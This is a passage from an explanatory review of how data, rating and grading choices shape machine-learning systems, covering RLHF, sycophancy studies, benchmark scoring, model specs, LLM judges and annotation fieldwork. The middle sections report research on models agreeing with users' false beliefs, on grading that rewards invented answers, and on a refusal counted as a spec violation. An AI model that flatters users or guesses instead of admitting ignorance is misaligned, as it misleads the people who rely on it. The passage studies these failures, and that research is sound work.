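Other evidence suggests that designers' choices can make little difference. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams received the same survey data on about 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age 9. They predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams chose their own features and methods, and tried many. Even the best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four predictors. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique.

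This is strong evidence that modelling choices can matter very little for accuracy. If the data contain only limited information about an outcome, many competent methods will find most of it, and none can be more accurate than that information allows. Cummings and Li's two models, whose accuracy on the driver data differed by less than one percentage point, fit this pattern.

The organisers of the challenge, however, had already decided for every team which outcomes to predict, how to measure them, which families to hold back for the test and how to score the entries. Decisions of this kind caused the large changes in accuracy in the work by Recht and colleagues and in the Martian terrain example.

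People also care about results other than accuracy. Simson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues in which many researchers tested the same hypothesis on the same data and reached very different conclusions. This is compatible with the challenge, because several models can predict equally well while giving different weight to each feature, especially when the features are related, as speed limit and road type are. Any of these models can be used to predict which accidents will be severe, but somebody deciding what to build needs to know which feature is responsible.

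Equally accurate models can also make different decisions about individuals. Two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong 24.1% of the time can disagree on between 0% and 48.2% of cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks, which had this error rate. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary test photographs and on 50.9% of a set of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings. In a system that decides on loans, a disagreement rate of 16% would mean that about one applicant in six got a different answer because of the seed.

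Recht and colleagues found that models kept their ranking on a different test, while D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary test scores were a poor guide to performance on damaged photographs. The two results are consistent. Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research, with original accuracies from about 20% to 83%, and differences that large show up on almost any similar test. The models that D'Amour and colleagues compared were equally good on the ordinary test, so their differences on damaged photographs had to come from something that test did not measure. A clinic choosing between an old eye-disease model and a much better new one can probably rely on the published scores. If the scores are nearly equal, it should try both models on images from its own camera.

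## Experiments on ratings and written rules for language models

The systems in the experiments above choose from a fixed list of answers, so an annotator can mark the right one. But a language model writes free text, and a request for advice has many acceptable replies. Developers therefore show raters two replies and ask which is better, or they write rules for good behaviour and have another model check replies against them. Both methods produce a *reward signal*, a score that determines which replies training makes more likely.

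### From comparisons to a reward

The process starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. It writes two answers to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developers repeat this for many thousands of prompts. They then fit a second model, the *preference model*, which gives every answer a score r. Most use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to connect the scores with raters' choices:

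P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Fitting the model reverses this calculation. If 70% of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The preference model can then score answers that no person has seen.

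Next, the language model writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an ideal version of it, in which

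new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The developers choose β, which controls how strongly training follows the scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the language model initially agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 80%. For simplicity, all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another. If 70% of raters prefer agreement, each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

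| β | Share of answers that agree, if 70% of raters prefer agreement | Share that agree, if 55% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 3 | 76% | 31% |
| 5 | 95% | 41% |
| 10 | more than 99% | 65% |

Strong training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into almost uniform behaviour. The formula also gives the same gap of 0.85 whether raters hold firm and opposite views or are all undecided and lean slightly towards A. In the first case, the smaller group's view can almost disappear from the model's answers, as with majority voting. Strong training can likewise amplify any leaning that raters share, including one that comes from their state while they work, the subject of *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

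The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with the false belief in only 0.1% of its answers, β = 3 raises that to just 1.3%, even when 70% of raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues also show that average scores can mislead. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for an unusually charming tenth, which score 4. Agreeing answers average only 0.4, so gentle training (β = 0.1) lowers their share from 20% to 19%. Stronger training (β = 1) instead raises it from 20% to 37%, because it gives much more weight to the charming answers. A team that checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement.

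Shapira and colleagues found that preference models often gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a false belief than to responses that corrected it. The difference in scores predicted whether further optimisation would increase agreement.

### Choosing the raters and the weights

Developers have to decide who compares the answers and what to ask them. These choices differ across three well-known data sets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, usually on answers from two different models. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. All three designs are defensible, but someone who asked the question may welcome agreement that an outside observer would mark down.

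Developers also combine several signals, and the weight given to each can decide which answer wins. Suppose a correction scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while an agreeing answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. With 60% of the weight on accuracy, the correction wins by 0.66 to 0.48. If the ratings stay the same but approval gets 60% of the weight, the agreeing answer wins by 0.62 to 0.54. As a real case, Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, in which the company blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals.

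### What raters favour

Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model agreeing with or flattering users when it should not. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, this reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

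Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF to find out whether raters had encouraged this. They used GPT-4 to record how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

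In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with it, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Fact-checking could correct the mistake of choosing a persuasive falsehood, but it would not change a preference for gentle corrections over blunt ones, which is a judgement call.

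The effect on trained models was mixed. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their errors. Some of this behaviour was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. A simpler method, in which the preference model picks the highest-scoring of several answers, provides the best evidence about the reward itself. Sharma and colleagues compared the ordinary preference model with a version prompted to favour truthful answers. The ordinary version consistently selected more sycophantic answers from the same language model, so the difference came from the scores.

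*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates users who were right from users who were wrong, which the analysis of HH-RLHF did not do. The distinction matters because agreeing with a correct claim is simply helpful. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 examples, the model matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less.

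| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

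Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have no general taste for flattery. The preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena is a large exception, and training can amplify even a weak preference. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, more than the 55% in the second column of the amplification table. Some of the Chatbot Arena answers may have won for other reasons, such as being clearer, and the researchers did not train models on the data to find out.

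They suggest that the data sets differ because of who rated the answers and what the raters had to do. This is plausible but untested, because the prompts and answers differed too. An experiment like those on labelling would give the same pairs of answers to people who asked the question and people who did not.

Recent work also finds that the result depends on the kind of agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that 63% of human answers to open-ended questions on the ELEPHANT benchmark also accepted the user's framing.

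*Don't Blame The Preferences* also measured sycophancy at each released stage of training for three open models, which could show when the behaviour appears. But its starting level is hard to measure, because models trained only to predict text gave coherent and relevant answers 15% to 48% of the time.

The definition of sycophancy can reverse a comparison between models. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that mainly measures explicit agreement about facts and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A company could therefore truthfully report either result by using only one of these tests.

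### Changing the rubric

Many developers now have a language model rate answers using a written *rubric* that lists what a good answer should contain. This makes controlled experiments much easier, because researchers can rewrite the rubric and keep everything else the same.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to lead a judge to reward agreement. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and tested every copy on the same questions.

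After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to follow the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped.

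This is good evidence that the wording of a rubric can change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose values that were likely to produce the effect. When they drew 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. Valuing supportiveness is a defensible judgement call, but telling a judge to reward silence about factual errors looks more like a mistake that somebody reading the rubric would have corrected. A team that generates its rubrics automatically may never read them.

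Developers can also make a model agree with users more after training, without any ratings. Many assistants keep a profile of the user and add it to each request. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The results show that sycophantic answers need not come from the raters, although the people and questions were synthetic, so the figures do not measure how often real users get such answers.

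### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers also judge language models by their scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading them encourages models to invent facts. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance even for a stranger's birthday, where the chance of success is about 1 in 365.

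Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say that it does not know. The calculation is the same as for a website deciding when to remove a comment, with a false statement in place of a false alarm.

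Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. For the remaining 30, one model responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right.

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 70 | 52 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | 70 | 4 |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | 70 | −140 |

If false statements lose no points, the model that makes 24 of them ranks first. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

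This grading is defensible for any one benchmark, since it is simple and many school exams work the same way. The problem is that nearly every benchmark uses it, so a developer who trains a cautious model drops in most of the rankings at once. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for invented facts would help much, and want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

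Kalai and colleagues show what the grading rewards but not how many false statements it causes. They did not train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results. Some invented facts also originate before grading. They prove that a model trained to predict text will make errors about arbitrary facts even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before raters or benchmarks have any influence. Better grading could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday, but would not give it the missing information.

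Choosing the threshold t requires a judgement about harm, because a false statement about a drug dose is worse than one about a film. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can reflect the harm errors would do in every use. They argue that stating the threshold at least makes the grading fair, since a good model can adjust its caution to match.

### Written rules that conflict

Companies also write long documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them to produce training signals. Some are internal, as Meta's chatbot standards were, while OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec*. The rules can contradict each other or leave some cases undecided.

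Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated requests that set one good principle against another. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations, and had three language models write requests in which the two values conflict. To sharpen the conflicts, they added versions in which the user already leans towards one side, which brought the total to more than 410,000 usable requests. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, but following that instruction may harm the business.

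Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for scoring answers from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). A model then placed all twelve answers on the scale, and Zhang and colleagues used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. Of 300,000 sufficiently distinct requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. These requests were built to cause conflict, so the models would disagree less often in ordinary use.

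Differences between companies' models could reflect different rules, so Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, which should all follow the Model Spec. Three judge models checked their answers against it. All five answers failed the check for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies.

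The Model Spec asks models to assume that users have good intentions, and also to avoid giving dangerous help. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, helping may break the second rule and refusing may break the first. The Spec also tells models to take an objective point of view. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both had broken the rule, although both answers were reasonable and it is unclear what a neutral answer would be.

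Hard requests could also cause both the disagreement and the failures, even if the rules were clear. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to rewrite a rule, retrain a model on the new version, and check whether its answers to the same requests became more consistent. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, so their results are better evidence of where the rules are unclear than of what the unclear rules cause.

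Models that agree with each other may still be breaking the rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the Model Spec tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, but someone who prioritizes the spec's rules on factual accuracy could defend the refusal.

The judges often disagreed about which answers complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers. Average agreement was about 72%, but chance alone would produce about 52%, which gives a kappa of 0.42. This is close to the 0.45 that crowdworkers reached on a similar measure when labelling personal attacks in the Wikipedia data.

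In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights.

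The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. On the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. A company reporting how well its models follow its rules would have to choose one of these figures or one in between.

### Language models as judges

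The main argument for model judges is scale. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had models judge about 17,800 conversations in which other models offered emotional support, at a cost of about $541, or three cents per conversation. This let them compare 49 models on several separate qualities. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the average score barely changed, but the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.4 points on a ten-point scale.

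Huang and colleagues also argue that model judges are more consistent than people, whose ratings of such conversations correlate at only about 0.45. Judges from five model families correlated at between 0.47 and 0.63, and reached about 0.84 as a group. Part of that gain comes from averaging, which would help people too. By the standard formula for averaging k raters whose ratings correlate at ρ,

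kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

five people with a correlation of 0.45 would reach about 0.80 as a group. On these numbers, models have a clear advantage in cost but only a small one in consistency.

A single judge can also look more reliable than it is. When Huang and colleagues ran their main judge twice on the same conversations, its scores hardly changed. Scores varied about fifteen times as much between different judges as between those two runs. A team that checked only whether its judge gave consistent scores when rerun would have missed nearly all of this variation. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that some judges give inconsistent scores even when rerun on the same text, across several kinds of text-generation task.

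Rewriting the rubric around things a judge can count reduced the spread between strong judges' scores by 85% but barely helped a weak judge. This makes the judges more reliable but not necessarily more valid. On a separate set of human conversations, the judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.40 with people's ratings, and 0.15 on another measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not replace a study in which people use the same rubric.

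The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built did far better, with 92% agreement. The figures are not directly comparable, but it probably also matters that this grader applied a detailed guide and that the researchers had discussed their own conflicting labels before settling them. Model judges may therefore suit prescriptive labelling, where everyone applies one rule, better than descriptive labelling, which asks how people react.

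### Checking a judge when two ratings are defensible

Before relying on a language model as a judge, teams usually compare its ratings with human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this comparison can favour the wrong judge. Most rating tasks force people to choose one answer, even if they think two are reasonable. The alternative is to let them mark every answer they consider reasonable, a selection the paper calls a *response set*.

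Imagine two comments that 100 people rate as toxic or not toxic.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Forced to choose, say "toxic" | Accept "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Second comment | 0 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

The second comment gets 30 "toxic" ratings because the undecided people split evenly between the two answers. Both comments therefore have the same forced ratings, but a site that removes anything most people could reasonably call toxic should remove only the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the forced ratings alone can distinguish the two comments.

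The same problem affects comparisons between people and models. Suppose a human rater and a model judge would both label a comment borderline, but if forced to choose, the human defaults to "not toxic" and the model to "toxic". The usual check counts this as a disagreement. Another judge could match the human's forced answers while differing on which comments are borderline.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries, for example, the estimated chance that a model also accepted the favourable answer after choosing the unfavourable one ranged from 10% to 53%. On the toxicity task, the usual check ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the models were judged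 against response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

That reversal depends on how often people see both answers as reasonable. The existing data contained only forced human ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, using a range of values for that rate. When the rate was low, the best of the usual measures worked almost as well as the new one. The experiments show that the usual check can fail badly, but a team needs human response sets from its own task to know whether it does.

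Collecting these ratings need not be expensive, since 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the problem in the simulations. A team can also add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues would let whoever uses the ratings decide how to treat the "maybe" cases, because a children's forum and a research archive may want to handle borderline comments differently.

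### Copying or narrowing human judgement

Munir and colleagues fear that using language models as annotators will replace a range of human views with a single one. Later models would then learn from data that earlier models had approved, and views missing from the first round would stay missing. They cite evidence that automated systems handle minority dialects and young people's slang badly, so speakers of those dialects and young people could lose the most. Their review gives reasons to expect this narrowing but does not measure it over successive generations of models.

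In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama seemed to share an interpretation that people working alone did not. But the three judges in the work by Zhang and colleagues came from different companies and disagreed on more than a quarter of answers, so not all models read a rule the same way. Using judges from several companies should preserve some variety in interpretation, though it may not resemble the variety among people.

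A single model judge that gives one verdict per answer leaves no record of how people would have disagreed. If 30% of human raters reject an answer, their votes stay in the data, and a team that later worries about the minority can look them up. Running the model judge again shows how much its own verdicts vary, but not how many people would have rejected the answer.

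## Field studies of teams at work

Experiments can show that a choice changes what a system does, but researchers decide in advance which choices to test. In a company, people often make such choices without noticing. Field researchers work alongside the staff, sit in on meetings, or interview people afterwards. They can find out which alternatives a team had and why it rejected them, but they rarely see what a rejected alternative would have done.

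### From a business goal to a prediction target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied how a team decided what to predict. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, where he did more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. The paper describes a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor or short credit histories who want to finance a car, and sells these details to car dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

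| What the team tried to predict | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| Whether a lead is good | Staff disagreed about what "good" meant, such as a high salary or wanting a car the dealer had in stock |
| Whether a particular dealer would finance the person | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| The person's range of credit scores | Suppliers used overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500 |
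| Whether the person's score is above 500 | The best model did only slightly better than a coin flip |

The cut-off of 500 came from market research and word of mouth, which suggested that people above it were much more likely to get a loan. It also made the overlapping ranges easier to handle, since most of them fell entirely on one side of it. But many people were in the 476–525 range, which included scores on both sides. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads and could not legally get exact scores without people's consent. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether the data would help without paying for it first. It decided against buying the data, and the project stopped two months later.

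Each new target was a reasonable response to a problem with the previous one, but the second and the last affect people differently. A system that matched leads to dealers could send someone with a score of 480 to the dealer most likely to accept them. A system built on the cut-off would drop that person, even if some dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching is fairer. It would learn from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, whereas the cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they used to turn away. The team did not explicitly discuss these differences and chose its target mainly by what the available data allowed.

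The data scientists advised CarCorp to start collecting dealers' decisions, which would have taken time but was a defensible alternative. Since the model never went into use, it harmed nobody, and the case cannot show how often a change of target does harm. It does show how hard it would be to identify a change of target as the cause of a failure later. The data scientist blamed the failure on the data, while a business analyst blamed the problem itself, because people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for thousands. The analyst's explanation assumed that the task was to separate scores above and below 500, which nobody had set out to do.

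### Who decides what a label means

Annotators usually receive their categories from someone else. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with around 60 freelancers. They conducted 24 interviews at these companies, at three other annotation companies and at a Berlin firm that commissions labelled images.

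One client of the Sofia company wanted labelled faces for phone software. It emailed instructions for annotators to mark each face as male or female, assign it to an age band, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The age bands mistakenly overlap, so a 16-year-old counts as both a child and an adult. Any list of ethnicities involves judgement calls, but this one separates Japanese from Korean faces and has no category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's annotators came from. The annotators told Miceli and colleagues that the work was easy, and the one who managed the project said nobody had asked him a question about it.

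When annotators had questions, both companies tended to send the questions up the hierarchy instead of having annotators discuss them. In Buenos Aires, a question could go from a reviewer to a team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to the client. A reviewer there recalled being sure of her interpretation until a client rejected it, and concluded that she "had been wrong all along". She may have made a mistake, or she and the client may have judged the case differently. The companies documented little of this process, so someone using the data later could not find out which had happened.

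Clients influenced the labels even when they gave no instructions. A potential client asked the Buenos Aires company to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and let the team choose the categories. The team began with five, including cars, trucks and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks while watching the video. They were unsure whether an SUV was a car. The quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, each person counted only one category, which made the counts hard to check. The analyst said the client would not pay for cross-checking.

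Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients and managers impose their interpretations on annotators, who mostly come to see these interpretations as obvious. They think research on biased labels has paid too much attention to annotators' own opinions. However, they did not measure how much either influence changes the labels, and they call power relations only "as problematic as" individual subjectivity. Their choice of companies also favours their explanation, because they looked for clear hierarchies, where they expected decisions to be easier to trace and conflicts over power to be more visible. Annotators in Sofia might have called their work easy whatever they thought of it, because the founder helped to arrange the interviews and a colleague translated for some of them.

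Other researchers put more weight on who the annotators are. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), a review of earlier work, argues that annotators' perspectives can become part of the labels and affect later models. Arzberger et al. (2026) apply a similar argument to the people whose value judgements developers use to align AI systems. They object to treating these annotators as interchangeable, because whether a text seems fair to an annotator depends partly on their experiences, culture and identity, and which of these matters changes with the situation.

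The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research in which most practitioners accepted that annotator diversity affects a data set, but few recruited with it in mind. They often chose annotators by language or location and gave little weight to the annotators' experience. Some justified this by saying their tasks had objective answers.

Both explanations could be right, because an annotator's background may matter most when the instructions leave a lot open. An experiment could test this by recruiting two groups with different backgrounds and randomly giving each person a strict guide, a lenient guide or no guide. Everyone would label the same comments. The results might look like these invented figures:

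| Instructions | Comments group 1 labels as attacks | Comments group 2 labels as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict guide | 45% | 47% |
| Lenient guide | 30% | 32% |
| Only the question "Is this an attack?" | 29% | 44% |

Here, switching guides changes the labels by 15 percentage points, while groups using the same guide differ by only 2. Without a guide, the groups differ by 15 points. With these results, Miceli and colleagues would be right about companies that enforce a guide, and the researchers who emphasise identity would be right about open questions. If the groups still differed by 15 points under both guides, identity would matter at those companies too. Training a model on each of the six sets of labels would show whether the differences carried over to the models. Sap and colleagues' study of annotators' beliefs resembles the bottom row.

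Annotation companies could provide cheaper evidence by saving each label before and after review. The share of labels that reviewers and clients changed would measure how often they overruled annotators. It would still understate the client's influence, because annotators such as the petrol-station team try to anticipate what the client wants.

### Making data sets under pressure

Annotators have more say when they also run the project, and most of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had done both. Teams that include subject experts may work out their categories as they go. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021) examines such teams and describes three patterns, which it calls principled, iterative and improvisational design. Revising the categories can improve them, but unless someone goes back to the early items, the data set will contain labels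 made under different rules.

For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had created data sets for machine learning, including some of the most influential. They conducted the interviews remotely between July and September 2022. Most of the creators worked at universities or non-profit organisations, since company employees were generally reluctant to talk. The findings may therefore not apply to the data that large AI companies collect for themselves.

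Limited time and money shaped many of the decisions. One creator of IKEA Assembly, a set of recordings of people putting furniture together, had wanted a balance of men and women. The team was short of time and money and did not want to discard recordings, so it kept them all and ended up with too many men. A smaller, balanced set would also have been defensible. Other creators mentioned conference deadlines, funding pressures and the fear that a rival was building something similar.

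The text collections used to train language models are so large that their creators cannot check them properly. A creator of C4, a collection of web text, said that a data set eventually becomes too large to audit, especially by hand. Common Crawl releases 200 to 300 terabytes of text from the web every month, and OpenAI's GPT-3 used 41 months of it. One of the people who run Common Crawl told Orr and Crawford that Common Crawl concentrates on improving future collections rather than fixing old ones. But old data sets often remain in use for years.

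The creators often suggested that enough data would outweigh the bad material, and some expected this to reduce the effect of harmful content too. More data can offset random errors, but not a prejudice that many websites share. Orr and Crawford recorded these beliefs and did not test whether larger data sets had reduced either problem.

### Problems that appear years later

Data problems sometimes come to light only after a system is in use. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), all at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 were based in or worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa. The practitioners built systems for uses such as medicine, farming and conservation, where failures can hurt people. The researchers looked for "data cascades",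 in which data problems build up and cause damage later. Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 had experienced two or more.

| Source of the cascade | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the physical world | 29 | Weather shifts a camera slightly, and the system fails to detect traffic violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 23 | A model for predicting poaching learns from data that omit most attacks |
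| Conflicting incentives | 17 | Field workers forget to reset a GPS app, which then records every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation | 11 | Collaborators change how they organise the data, and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

In the poaching case, a developer's team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. They trained it on data about past attacks without learning enough from the patrollers about what the data left out. After the team deployed the model, patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The developers discovered that most attacks were missing from the data only after they worked more closely with the patrollers. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that following the predictions could have concentrated the patrollers' already limited resources in some areas and left others open to poachers, but they do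 not report that this happened.

A test on the same records would have missed the problem too, but asking the patrollers earlier might have revealed it. Using the records was more a mistake than a judgement call, because nobody who knew that most attacks were missing would have treated them as complete.

Another developer in India trained a model on insurers' past claim decisions and estimated that 10% to 15% of those decisions were wrong. The developer also said that two people can disagree about whether to accept a claim, and that nobody could go back and correct the old decisions. Some of these labels were probably mistakes and others judgement calls, but the data do not show how many were of each kind.

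Some teams had an alternative that other teams used successfully. Developers of systems for detecting eye disease trained them on clean images. The systems were highly accurate in development, but specks of dust on real images caused failures. A few practitioners avoided this kind of problem by deliberately including poor images in the training data. This is good evidence that the developers could have done the same, though retraining the failed systems on dusty images would better test whether training on clean images caused the failures.

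The 92% is the share of these practitioners who described a cascade, not the share of AI projects that fail. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and asked specifically about data problems. Practitioners relied on memory, sometimes of problems that had taken two or three years to appear, and no project had a second version to check their explanations against. The researchers sorted the answers into categories through discussion, without measuring how often they agreed. This is common in interview research, but it means the counts in the table also depend on judgement calls. For example, missing information about a data set could count as poor documentation or as a lack of expertise. Some of the problems, such as a dirty lens, did not come from a judgement call.

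### Five tools in one hospital

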